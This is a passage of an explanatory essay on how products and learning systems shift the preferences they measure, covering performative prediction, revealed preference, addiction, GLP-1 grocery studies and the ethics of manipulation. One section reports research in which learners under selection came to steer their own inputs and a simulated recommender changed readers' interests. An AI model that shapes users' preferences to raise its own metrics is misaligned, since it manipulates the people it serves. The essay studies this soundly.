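In the original framework, the data depend only on the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets them depend on earlier data too. In one of its examples, the response to the current model replaces a fixed share of the old data each round. When that share is one half, this is the rule for h. Brown and colleagues also observe that repeated retraining uses what it has learned but never explores, which is why the short-sighted company needed an accident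 to leave the plain recipe.

A company would not find the problem by reviewing its past sales. After three periods of the plain recipe, it would calculate that the intense one would have sold these customers 15 packs instead of 18. After three periods of the intense recipe, it would calculate that the plain one would have sold 13 packs (6, 4 and 3) instead of 18.75. Either way, the company would conclude that it had sold the better recipe, because the calculation takes the customers' tastes as given. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

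Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that this pattern holds on average for any updating rule that eventually does as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, even when the data depend on the whole history of earlier models. Common versions of gradient descent, a standard way of training AI models, meet this condition. Farina and Perdomo think this result explains why such feedback loops tend to settle. They also point out that a stable solution can be the worst one available.

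*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The paper distinguishes changes in individual users' interests from changes in who the users are. Sales of an intensely flavored cracker could rise because people who dislike it leave and people who already like it arrive. A company that saw only total sales could mistake this for a change in individual taste.

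Krueger and colleagues also tested whether selection can favor influence that no individual learner is optimizing for. In their game, one option gives an extra half point immediately, and the other adds a full point to the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should take the immediate half point, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many such learners together, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to choose the option with the delayed gain, although each still counted only the current round. This setup resembles the case of the companies that choose recipes at random.

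One type of short-sighted learner got stuck on the delayed option in three of five runs, even without selection. Its data on that option came mostly from rounds that its own earlier choices had improved, so it credited the option with the effect of those better conditions. A company could make a similar mistake if it compared this year's sales of the intense product with sales of the plain one from before the switch.

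In a simulated news service, selection among learners made predictions accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, so this result is evidence about the effects of selection, not about how real readers respond.

### What limits the effect

The cracker customers' taste changes quickly. The next table keeps the same sales formulas but slows the change.

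| Share of the remaining distance h moves each period | Shortest trial that favors intense | Periods of intense sales before a short-sighted company prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 2.6% | 35 | 6 |

The last row uses the yearly rate at which past experience loses influence in the brand study by Bronnenberg and colleagues, so each period is a year. No company would run a 35-year trial, and a brief supply problem would not shift taste enough to matter, but a recipe that stayed on sale for six years for some other reason could shift it enough.

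People's desire for variety can also limit the effect, as when soldiers tired of turkey tetrazzini. Suppose boredom cancels the whole gain in sales of the intense recipe, which stay at 5 packs, while plain sales still fall as h rises. The plain recipe then outsells the intense one in a trial of any length. But if a company accidentally sold the intense recipe for one period, the plain one would then sell only 4 packs. A short-sighted company would stay with the intense recipe and sell 5, fewer than it sold at the start. In this version, a company that planned four periods ahead would switch back, because the plain recipe would sell 20.25 packs over that time and the intense one 20.

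*The Effects of Sensitization and Habituation in Durable Goods Markets* models a related case in which owning a product first makes people more sensitive to quality and later less so. A short-sighted firm in the model ends up offering higher quality than people will pay for, and its sales drop steeply.

The effect of competition is harder to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behavior that it can cause. In their model, two firms with perfectly interchangeable products can be enough to reduce this power to zero. The cracker company might have a similar problem if its customers came to like intense crackers of every brand, because rivals could then sell to them without going through the weak first period. If customers became attached to the brand itself, starting early would help the company a great deal.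 In simulations by Bronnenberg and colleagues, a brand that entered a few years after its rival needed a large advantage, such as lower prices or more promotion, to catch up within the next decade.

Competition can make products more habit-forming. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models online services that can make themselves less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. When users have attention to spare, competition makes the services less addictive, because users can easily refuse to join one of them. When attention is scarce, each service gains mainly by taking time from the others, so competition makes them more addictive. Appetite is also limited, so rival snack makers might behave the same way. In this model, services that charge a fixed price regardless of use have no reason to be addictive, but a snack maker earns more with every pack sold.

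Harsh competition may also discourage experiments. *Competing Bandits* (2020) finds that it leads firms to choose whatever looks best at the moment, which leaves users worse off than if firms explored better. In the cracker market, the same caution would make a company less likely to find the intense recipe by chance.

Finally, buyers may foresee the change in their tastes. If wariness lowered first-period sales of the intense cracker from 5 packs to 4, the plain recipe would outsell it by 18 to 17.75 in the three-period trial, although the intense one would still sell more over four periods. People would be wary only if they expected the change to leave them worse off, for example because the company would raise prices once they were used to the product. *Price setting in forward-looking customer markets* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2011) shows that such buyers can restrain a company. The company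 wants to promise low prices now and raise them later, but because buyers understand this, it can gain by committing itself to a stable price.

Buyers who do not expect to form a habit do not restrain the seller in this way. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) finds that the seller's best contract for these buyers prices the first units below cost and later units above cost.

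## What purchases reveal about buyers' good

Suppose the cracker company has switched to its intense recipe and sales have gone up. Its managers might conclude that the new cracker is better for their customers, who were free to buy something else. That conclusion relies on three assumptions:

1. People buy what they prefer.
2. Getting what they prefer is good for them.
3. Their preferences do not depend on the product in question.

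Economists and philosophers have argued about all three for decades. A cracker that changes tastes would violate the third, but the first two determine how much the managers could learn from sales even if tastes never changed.

### Do people buy what they prefer?

Revealed preference is a method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, because economists could observe purchases but could not measure satisfaction directly. It requires only that choices be consistent. Suppose a shopper has $12, and crackers and juice cost $2 each. She buys four packs of crackers and two cartons of juice. She could have afforded two packs and four cartons, so her choice reveals that she prefers the basket with more crackers. If crackers then drop to $1 and she buys two packs and four cartons for $10, her choices conflict, because she could have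 bought her old basket for $8.

A conflict like this could mean her tastes have changed, but the test can easily miss a change. Suppose juice had dropped to $1 instead and she had only $8 to spend. She could no longer have afforded her old basket, so buying two packs and four cartons would look consistent whether or not her tastes had changed.

Purchases have an advantage over surveys because a shopper gives up money that could have gone toward something else, while a taster loses nothing by praising a sample. Economists can also predict how much juice people will buy at a new price without knowing why they buy it.

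Some economists go further and define preference as choice. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer, who regard "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms in standard economics. By that definition, people always buy what they prefer. But the second assumption then means that whatever people choose is good for them, which is much harder to defend. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast this behaviorist view with mentalism, which treats preferences as real states of mind. The managers need something like mentalism, because a pattern of behavior alone would give them little reason to think that anyone had benefited.

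Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A shopper who prefers low-salt crackers will buy salty ones if she wrongly thinks the store has no others. The philosopher Johanna Thoma replied in 2021 that economists can describe the options as the shopper sees them and still treat preferences as patterns in choice. Here, the shopper chose salty crackers over no crackers. That is a reasonable defense of the method for predicting behavior, but it doesn't help the managers much, because checkout scanners don't record what shoppers believed.

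Moral rules can also lead people to choose something other than what they prefer. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that people who follow a shared code may act as if they cared about one another when they don't, so an observer would infer preferences they don't have. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, gives the example of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. But the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, while still preferring the large one. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen concludes that a person's own welfare may be only one of several things they weigh when choosing.

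These objections matter less for crackers than for charity or voting. Regular buyers know what the cracker tastes like, they can see the alternatives on the shelf, and few of them buy it out of duty. So most of them probably prefer it to the other crackers when they buy it.

### Is getting what they prefer good for them?

The best argument for trusting people's preferences is that they usually know their own lives better than anyone else does. An official or economist who overrides a shopper's choice needs some other standard of what is good for her, and may use their own tastes. Experience also helps people choose well. Healthcare Economist (2008), a blog, summarizes work by Beshears and co-authors on when choices are a poor guide to what people really want. It says people probably get a better deal on groceries than on used cars because they have had more practice buying groceries.

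By that reasoning, the tenth purchase of a cracker is better evidence than the first, but the nine earlier packs may also have changed the buyer's taste. So the purchases that reflect the most experience are also the ones the product has had the most chance to influence.

People can also misjudge what they will want later. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine offering a diner a small payment if she correctly predicts whether she will choose an appetizer or a full entree at a future meal. If she is hungry now, she bets on the entree, and if she is full, she bets on the appetizer. But what she orders depends only on how hungry she is at that meal. Assuming she would like to win the money, she must be wrong about her future choices. This mistake is called projection bias, in which people underestimate how much their preferences will change when their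 state changes. Someone who starts eating a habit-forming snack could similarly underestimate how much they will want it in a year.

Köszegi and Rabin think economists can often correct for such mistakes, because people make them in predictable ways. Once economists know how a person errs, they can work out what she was trying to achieve. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, since economists still learn her goals from her own behavior.

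Failures of self-control are harder to deal with, because people can act against their goals without being mistaken about anything. The smokers who tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their limit chose both to smoke and to punish themselves for it. Purchase records would include only the cigarettes, not the smokers' desire to want fewer of them. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that online recommendation systems also miss this kind of desire.

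In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard for judging welfare when a person's choices conflict. Roughly, option A is better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a menu, that affect choices but shouldn't affect what we count as good for the person. If the person's choice between A and B changes with these conditions, the standard leaves the two unranked, unless there is good reason to disregard some of the choices, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

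A buyer may prefer the plain cracker before getting used to the intense one, and the intense cracker afterward. If eating history is an ancillary condition, the standard does not rank the two crackers. Disregarding the later choices because of habit would make the plain one better, while disregarding the earlier choices because of inexperience would make the intense one better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that deciding which conditions are ancillary requires value judgments from outside the framework. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to rely on evidence about how people process information, which would limit the need for such judgments. But a buyer with a new taste for salt may understand both crackers well, and then that evidence gives no reason to discard either set of choices.

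### Galbraith, Hayek and stable tastes

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known attack on the third assumption. He argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbors have, and he called this the dependence effect. Galbraith wrote that if demons gave a man a sudden passion for silk shirts or kitchenware every morning, we would have good reason to help him find those goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and getting the goods only made them more demanding, we would doubt that more goods were the solution.

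Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He argued that people are born with very few wants and learn nearly all the others from society. Nobody would want novels if no one had ever written any, he noted, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He also denied that any one producer can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many.

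Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying even if someone else created it. But his example of literature also counts against the cracker company's managers. People think literature is valuable because of what it adds to their lives, and continued sales of novels are only part of the evidence for that. His point about producers doesn't rule out the problem either, because a company can change its customers' taste for its own crackers without controlling their wants in general, and can do so by accident.

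George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the third assumption differently. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they argued that economists should treat basic tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their view, someone who listens to a lot of music and comes to enjoy it more has become better at appreciating it, while their basic tastes have stayed the same. They explained harmful addiction in a similar way, and Becker and Murphy later developed the idea into the theory of rational addiction. This approach helps in judging welfare because economists can use one unchanging formula to compare a person's satisfaction before and after an apparent change in taste, but that formula is hard to work out.

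### Equal gaps, different lives

The numbers below show how well off a buyer is with and without a product, before subtracting its price.

| | Buying | Going without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Later, if the buyer enjoys it more | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Later, if the buyer has a craving for it | 2 | −6 | 8 |

The gap between having the product and going without it is the most the buyer would give up to get it, so it determines whether they buy at a given price. The gap is 8 with either more enjoyment or a craving, so purchases would be identical even though the buyer's well-being would differ. If the price is equivalent to 4 on this scale, the buyer starts at 1 (5 − 4). More enjoyment raises them to 4, while a craving lowers them to −2, and they keep buying only because going without would leave them at −6.

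The same thing happens with any numbers. Let u(buy, h) and u(without, h) be how well off the buyer is at taste stock h. Now add any amount w(h) to both:

[u(buy, h) + w(h)] − [u(without, h) + w(h)] = u(buy, h) − u(without, h)

The added amount cancels, so it doesn't affect what a buyer with that taste stock chooses today. In the table, w is −6, meaning that having the craving makes the buyer worse off by 6 whether or not they buy.

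Köszegi and Rabin illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd example. A woman chooses cake over a painful death every time she has the choice. Her choices are still compatible with her being happiest if someone imposed the death on her without offering a choice, because no choice she makes can show how she would feel about having none. Everyone rejects this possibility because of what they assume about people, since her choices alone could not refute it. Likewise, a shopper at the shelf can choose whether to buy crackers, but not whether to have developed the craving for them.

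Treating basic tastes as stable, as Stigler and Becker did, does not solve this problem. Each outcome in the table could come from an unchanging formula, one in which past consumption makes the product more enjoyable, or one in which it makes going without it unpleasant. We can't tell from today's purchases which formula describes the buyer.

Earlier purchases could help show what is good for buyers if buyers look ahead. A person who expected the craving would foresee a gain of 1 now followed by a loss of 2 in every later period, and would not start unless they cared very little about the future. If informed, farsighted people start buying anyway, they probably expect to enjoy the product more than this example assumes. But this inference fails if buyers have projection bias, meaning they underestimate how their wants will change, and people with this bias are the most likely to start.

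### Judging by tastes before and after

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman evaluated advertising twice, once by the tastes people had before it and once by the tastes they had afterward. If both evaluations give the same result, economists can judge the advertising without deciding which tastes should count.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 packs a day at $3 each and makes them for $2 each. Spending another $100 a day on advertising would let it sell 50 more packs a day and charge 5 cents more for every pack. The extra packs would bring in about $50 in profit, and the higher price would add about another $50, so the advertising would roughly pay for itself.

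The $50 from the higher price, though, only moves from buyers to the company. Together, they gain only from the 50 extra packs, which are worth about $50 more to buyers than they cost to make. Since the advertising costs $100, the overall loss is about $50. This calculation uses buyers' tastes after the advertising. By their earlier tastes, the extra packs are worth less, so the loss is larger. Dixit and Norman showed that companies in several kinds of market would advertise too much by both standards, as long as advertising raises prices.

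Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected in 1979 that this method leaves out any benefit from the change in taste itself. This omission matters in the equal-gap example, where the buyer's old and new tastes both favor buying the product whether the buyer went from 5 to 8 or from 5 to 2. The method gives no clear answer for the two crackers, because buyers' old tastes favor the plain one and their new tastes favor the intense one.

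Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had proposed a different approach in 1971. A product is better in the long run, on his account, if people would move to it in steps, preferring each step by the tastes they have at the time. Suppose cracker buyers like a recipe slightly saltier than the one they are used to, up to a point. In grams of sodium per 100 g:

ideal = 0.4 + 0.6 × usual

Buyers used to 0.6 g like 0.76 g best. If they prefer whichever cracker is closer to their ideal, they will reject a jump to 1.0 g, because it is farther from 0.76 g than their current cracker is. But if the company moves to 0.76 g and waits until they get used to it, their ideal rises to about 0.86 g. After the next such change it rises to about 0.91 g, and with further changes it approaches 1.0 g. Buyers used to 1.0 g do not want to go back. By von Weizsäcker's criterion the saltiest cracker is therefore the best one,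 although the original buyers would have rejected it.

Robert Pollak criticized this approach in 1976. He showed that a consistent long-run ranking exists only under restrictive conditions, and he denied that it measures welfare even then. Buyers approve of each step, but they never compare having mild crackers and a taste for mild ones with having salty crackers and a taste for salty ones. They could approve of a step that left them less satisfied than before, as long as it made them even less satisfied with the previous recipe.

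Schools, jobs and markets all influence what people want and what they are able to enjoy. Herbert Gintis therefore argued in the early 1970s that economists should judge an economy both by how it helps people develop and by how well it satisfies the wants they end up with. This avoids treating people's final tastes as the standard, but it requires a view of what it means to develop well, which purchase data can't supply.

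### Evidence that could tell the cases apart

To tell whether a buyer has come to enjoy a product more or to crave it, a company would need to know how well off the buyer is both with the product and without it.

| Evidence | If the buyer enjoys it more | If the buyer has a craving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure while using it | Rises | Falls | People may rate it against what they are used to |
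| How they feel when it runs out | About as they did before they first tried it | Worse than they did then | Disappointment can look like craving |
| Paying for help to quit | Unlikely | More likely | They may want to quit for other reasons, such as health |
| Whether they would start again | Yes | No | People may defend their past choices |

Paying to quit is useful evidence because it is a choice about the habit itself. The buyer with the craving ends up at −2 in each period after paying the price. If going without for one period would end the craving for good, quitting would put the buyer at −6 in that period and at 0 from then on. Compared with continuing to buy, they would lose 4 at first, then gain 2 per period, and come out ahead from the fourth period. A buyer who had come to enjoy the product more would lose 4 in every period by quitting.

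Ratings of pleasure alone can be misleading. In the caffeinated soda trial, Keast and colleagues found that people drank about 50% more soda when it contained caffeine, though they liked it barely more. That seems closer to a craving than to greater enjoyment. But some people may have drunk it to feel more alert, a real benefit that a taste rating would miss.

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gave some newcomers the product for several months and others a substitute. Researchers would ask both groups to rate how they felt in general, then take the product away and ask again. If the group that had received it then reported feeling worse than the other group, and continued to for some time, that would be good evidence of a craving. Even so, the same score might mean something different to someone whose standards had changed.

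### Households that start taking GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, are a useful test of the managers' argument because they reduce people's appetite while the food in stores stays the same.

Business Standard's *Weight-loss drugs cut UK grocery spending by £1 billion, study finds* (2026) reports the latest British figures, from the market research firm Worldpanel by Numerator. Households with at least one user of the drugs bought 415 million fewer food items in the year after first use, and the drugs have reduced annual grocery spending by more than £1 billion. In June, Food Manufacture's *GLP-1s take £780M bite from Britain’s grocery bills* (2026) reported reductions of 299 million packs and £780 million, or £418 per household compared with households without a user. Between the two reports, the share of households with a user rose from 6.3% to 8.5%, an increase of about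 35%, while the drop in items grew by 39%. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from more households using the drugs, rather than from each household cutting back further.

Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler published a more detailed study of American households in 2026, which CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games* summarizes. They matched 2,602 households in which someone had started a GLP-1 drug with similar households in which no one had, and compared how their spending changed. Grocery spending fell 5.3% in the first six months (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.8%). Spending on chips and other savory snacks fell 10.1%, and spending on cookies fell 6.5%. The number of items fell by a similar proportion, so people were buying less food, not just cheaper food. In months 7 to 12, the reduction in spending shrank to about 4%.

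The two groups had followed similar trends before anyone started the drug, which makes it less likely that the drop was already under way. The similar trends don't rule out other changes that began at the same time as the drug, such as a diet. Feler works for Numerator, which supplied the data and also owns the British panel.

Spending on meat, eggs, bread and vegetables also fell. If higher sales show that a product has become better for buyers, lower sales should show that it has become worse, and by that reasoning vegetables became worse for buyers when someone in their household began taking a drug. The managers could fairly reply that their argument applies only while preferences stay the same, and that the drug changed them. But then the argument also doesn't apply to any cracker that changes its buyers' preferences.

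GLP-1 drugs seem to reduce how much people buy more than they change people's tastes. Sørensen, Møller and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Food Purchases After Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Initiation*, studied supermarket receipts from 293 Danes who had started one of these drugs. The average sugar content of what they bought fell from 15.7 to 15.1 g per 100 g, and the calories fell from 209.4 to 207.3 per 100 g. The share of ultra-processed food also fell, while the comparison group's purchases mostly changed in the opposite direction. Sørensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference may be due to people starting to try to lose weight.

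Lower spending alone doesn't show whether the drug's users are better off. For the buyer in the earlier example, buying was worth 8 more than going without. If the drug reduces that gap to 3, the buyer stops buying at a price of 4. The drug might do this by easing a craving, so that going without rises from −6 to −1 while buying stays at 2 before the price. The buyer then moves from −2 to −1 and is slightly better off. But if the drug dulls the pleasure of eating, so that buying falls from 8 to 3 while going without stays at 0, the buyer moves from 4 to 0 and is worse off. These figures leave out the drug's price and its effects on health.

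Food Manufacture reports that in Worldpanel's survey, 54% of users had fewer cravings and less "food noise", while 11% no longer enjoyed their favorite food and drink. Relief from craving appears to be much more common than loss of pleasure, though the survey did not measure how much either mattered to people.

Some products sold better because they relieve the drugs' side effects, which can include dry mouth and bad breath. Spending on chewing gum rose 24 percentage points more in user households than in others, and spending on mouthwash rose 20 points more. Going without gum had become less pleasant, as it does for the buyer with a craving, but the gum itself had not improved. A gum maker that looked only at its sales could easily conclude that customers were enjoying gum more.

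Choosing to start the drug provides evidence that grocery purchases can't. People who pay for it choose to live with a smaller appetite, which suggests that many of them don't regard their earlier food purchases as a good guide to what is best for them. Their choice is weaker evidence that they wanted to be rid of cravings as such, because 68% of British users take the drugs specifically to lose weight.

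In the American study, 34% of the households that started a drug stopped during the study. Their grocery spending returned to about its earlier level, but their spending on candy and chocolate rose to 11.4% above where it had been. They may have enjoyed candy more after a break from it, or their hunger may have come back stronger than before. In Britain, 41% of those who stopped in 2026 did so because the drug was too expensive, so stopping doesn't necessarily mean that people are choosing their old appetite over the new one.

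## Which changes of taste wrong the buyer

Even a perfect measure of buyers' well-being would not be enough to determine which changes of taste are objectionable. A company does not wrong its customers by selling a food that turns out to be unhealthy in a way nobody could have foreseen, though it leaves them worse off. It can also wrong customers who end up no worse off. If a baker secretly cut the salt in his bread, his customers might become healthier, but some would still object that he should have told them.

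### Five explanations for the same purchases

Suppose a woman who never used to buy olives now buys a jar every week. Several things could have happened.

| Explanation | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Discovery | She would have liked olives all along and has now found out |
| Acquired taste | She disliked olives, ate them several times and came to like them |
| Habit | She takes a jar from the shelf each week without thinking about it |
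| Dependence | Going without olives has become unpleasant |
| Manipulation | Someone got her to buy them by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness in her judgment |

Manipulation is a way of influencing the buyer, while the other four are changes in the buyer herself, so manipulation can accompany any of them. For example, a seller could trick her into trying an olive, and she could then discover that she likes it. The other four can also overlap. Regular coffee drinkers may have an acquired taste, a habit and a dependence on caffeine.

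### Discovering a taste

Discovery is easy to mistake for a change of taste. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a buyer whose tastes never change but who has to learn what they are. Each time she consumes something, she experiences this much satisfaction:

u = α + x′β + ε

Here x lists how much of each good she consumes, β lists how much she truly likes each one, α is a baseline she already knows, and ε is chance, such as a bad batch. She never observes β directly, so she estimates it by finding the values that best fit all her past experiences. If the baseline is zero and she eats equal portions of a single good, her estimate is the average of those experiences.

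Suppose a buyer's true liking for olives is 5. The first one she tries, at a party, is unpleasantly salty and gives her a satisfaction of only 1. Later ones give her 6, 5, 7 and 6. Her estimate, the average so far, therefore goes from 1 to 3.5, 4, 4.75 and 5. If a portion costs the equivalent of 4.5, she starts buying olives after the fourth tasting. A store's records would look the same if she had acquired a new taste.

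Sellers can affect what a buyer learns by deciding which goods she tries together. Suppose she always eats cheese and crackers together. The cheese is worth 6 to her and the cracker 2, but she believes each is worth 4. She expects 8 from the pair and, apart from chance, gets 8, so she has no reason to correct either estimate. She will keep paying up to 4 for crackers that are worth 2 to her. Eating a cracker by itself would reveal the mistake.

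Della Lena and colleagues prove that a buyer learns the most by trying goods one at a time, and that bundles like this one stop her learning. A seller who knows nothing about her tastes can still slow her learning by pairing goods she has often had together. The researchers cite Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows in the late 1990s, which limited people's experience of rival browsers. In their model, overpaying only moves money from buyer to seller, but choosing the wrong mix of goods can leave both worse off. A seller who deliberately kept the cracker buyer from finding out would be exploiting her mistake without changing her taste.

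Some patterns would help separate discovery from a change of taste. In the olive example, the second tasting moved the estimate by 2.5 points and the fifth by only 0.25, because each new experience counts for less. The model also assumes that buyers don't forget, so a long break should make no difference. People's preferred level of salt doesn't fit this pattern, since it can rise and fall with their intake. But a taste that changed once and then stayed the same could produce the same purchases as discovery. The model assumes tastes are fixed, so it can't be used to prove that they are.

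### Five tests on five cases

Writers on autonomy and manipulation have suggested several signs that a change of taste is objectionable. The table applies five of them to typical buyers. In the table, the salt cut is gradual and unannounced, and the cigarettes were designed around delivering nicotine. Some of the answers are disputable.

| Test | Olives | Coffee | Secret salt cut | Cigarettes | Sweetened food for toddlers |
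|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self reject the change? | Rarely | Sometimes, because of the dependence | Sometimes | Usually | A toddler has no view on it |
| Does the later self disown it on reflection? | No | Sometimes | Probably rarely | Often | Probably rarely |
| Does it bypass judgment? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to reverse? | No | Somewhat | No | Yes | Uncertain |
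| Does the seller gain at the buyer's cost? | No | Usually not | No | Yes | Often |

Cigarettes do badly on every test and olives do well on nearly all of them, so these two cases give little reason to prefer one test to another. Most of the disagreement is over the salt cut and the toddlers' food.

### Asking the earlier self

In an old joke, a man is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. He confuses disliking spinach with not wanting to like it. Someone who hates olives might be happy to start enjoying them. Young smokers seem to be in the opposite position. They want cigarettes now but don't seem to want to keep wanting them, since most expect to quit.

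The earlier self may also know too little to judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what a durian, a pungent tropical fruit, tastes like until they have tried one. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, also change what a person cares about. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but their recommendation rests on preferences they gained by becoming vampires. A human therefore can't infer from their enthusiasm whether the change would be good by human standards.

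Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life and preferences would be like. This advice is reasonable for olives, because a person can find out by eating one and stop if they hate it, but much worse for cigarettes, because a person can become dependent while finding out.

Toddlers can't say whether they agree to a change in their tastes. Parents usually answer for them, but a parent who buys a pot of sweetened yogurt has agreed only to that pot and may not have considered whether the child will come to expect all yogurt to be sweet. A child's refusal would also be a poor guide, since many children refuse vegetables they later enjoy.

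### Asking the later self

The later self at least knows what the new taste is like. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Brown bases an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself, partly on this distinction, and part of being authentic is acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. Brown's examples of people who fail at this are an addict who tries to quit and can't, and a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. The smokers who tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their limit are like the addict.

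A buyer's endorsement of a change in her tastes is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, because the change itself can produce the endorsement. One additive might make people crave a snack they wish they didn't crave, while another causes the same craving and also makes them approve of it. The second additive changes people more, but only it would pass a test based on endorsement. An adult who grew up on sweetened food may sincerely prefer it and see nothing wrong with how she came to prefer it, whether or not the food formed her standards.

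In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a related problem, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can have, without noticing that this is why they want it. The fox's contentment is therefore no reason to keep grapes out of its reach. Similarly, if stores stopped selling a plain cracker, shoppers might decide that plain crackers had always been dull.

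Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with "character planning", in which people deliberately train themselves to want something else. A woman who keeps eating olives because she would like to enjoy them is doing this, which is one reason her case seems harmless. He also pointed out that a preference someone has learned by trying both options should last when the old option becomes available again, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse, so the fox would probably want the grapes if the branch dropped.

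A change that reverses easily is suspect by this standard but reassuring under the test in the table. The standards differ because Elster wanted to know whether a preference is good evidence of what benefits a person, while the test in the table concerns how badly off someone would be if the change turned out to be a mistake. A preference can also last without being learned. A smoker may keep wanting cigarettes because of dependence, even while knowing well what life was like without them.

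The later self's opinion is more useful when combined with a question John Christman proposed in his 1991 paper *Autonomy and Personal History*: would people have resisted the change if they had paid attention to how it was happening, with their ability to reflect intact? Many smokers would probably have resisted if they had watched engineers adjusting the nicotine. Bread buyers might not have minded the salt cut. The question is hardest to answer for toddlers, since the only person available to answer it is an adult whom the change may have shaped.

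The other addition is self-understanding, which Brown treats as a separate part of authenticity. For Brown, a desire can be a person's own even if someone else prompted it. The lawyer may start wanting to paint only when a colleague asks whether she sees herself practicing law forever. But people also need to know important things about themselves, and advice helps them most when they know the reasons for it.

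Brown applies this to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. Their recommendations can lead users to question who they are, which may help users understand themselves. But users who can't tell why an item appeared may draw false conclusions about their own character, so Brown favors systems that users can control and that explain their choices. A cracker buyer who fully endorses her taste for salt could make the same kind of mistake by believing that she has always had it. Telling her where the taste came from would give her a chance to reconsider it.

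### Judgment, reversal and cost

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does too little to engage people's capacity to think a choice over. The cigarettes fit this definition because smokers could not weigh a fact about nicotine that the makers were hiding. The definition also fits the case of toddlers, who have little of this capacity.

Taken strictly, though, the test counts too many changes of taste as wrongs. People come to enjoy olives mostly by tasting them repeatedly, not by reasoning. Secretly cutting the salt in a food bypasses buyers' judgment almost completely, since it works only if nobody notices.

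A milder version of the test is whether the influence could still work if buyers knew about it. The olive eater can know exactly how tastes develop and still acquire this one. A baker could announce that he will reduce salt over the next year, without saying in which weeks, and customers who objected could go elsewhere. That would remove most of the complaint against him. The most he could say in defense of secrecy is that some people expect low-salt bread to taste bad, and so would dislike bread they would otherwise have enjoyed. A cigarette company making the same kind of disclosure would have had to announce that it was keeping nicotine high enough to make quitting difficult.

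How hard a change is to reverse is weak evidence of whether it was wrong. People can't unlearn how to read, and few regret learning. Coffee drinkers who quit often have headaches for some days, which is a minor harm. But if a change will be hard to reverse, that is a reason to be more careful beforehand and to ask for clearer consent.

Judging whether the seller gains by harming the buyer requires a measure of harm, which purchases don't provide. This hardly matters for cigarettes, because almost anyone would consider lung cancer a harm, both before and after taking up smoking. Tooth decay is a similarly clear harm to toddlers who eat sweetened food. The evidence that early sweetness permanently changes taste is weak, so the stronger objection to sweetened toddler food is the sugar itself.

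The cost test identifies harm, and the disclosure test identifies people who had no fair chance to object. The strongest complaints meet both tests and cite a harm that does not depend on the changed taste. On this view, secretly cutting the salt is a small wrong with a good result, and the olive case involves no wrong. Selling sweetened toddler food can be a serious wrong even if the child grows up grateful for it, provided the damage is real and the seller misled the parents about it.

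### Does intent matter?

A company that keeps whatever sells can change buyers' tastes by accident. An accidental dependence is as unpleasant for the buyer as a planned one, and there is as much reason to undo it. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame or punish.

Many philosophers think manipulation requires an intention to influence someone. Michael Klenk argues that carelessness is enough, so a person can manipulate others by choosing whatever influence works without caring whether it gives them good reasons to act. A company that looks only at sales comes close to this description. But it would be unfair to call the company careless about an effect it had no reason to suspect. The accusation becomes fair only once the company has seen evidence that its product changes what buyers want, or has avoided looking for any.

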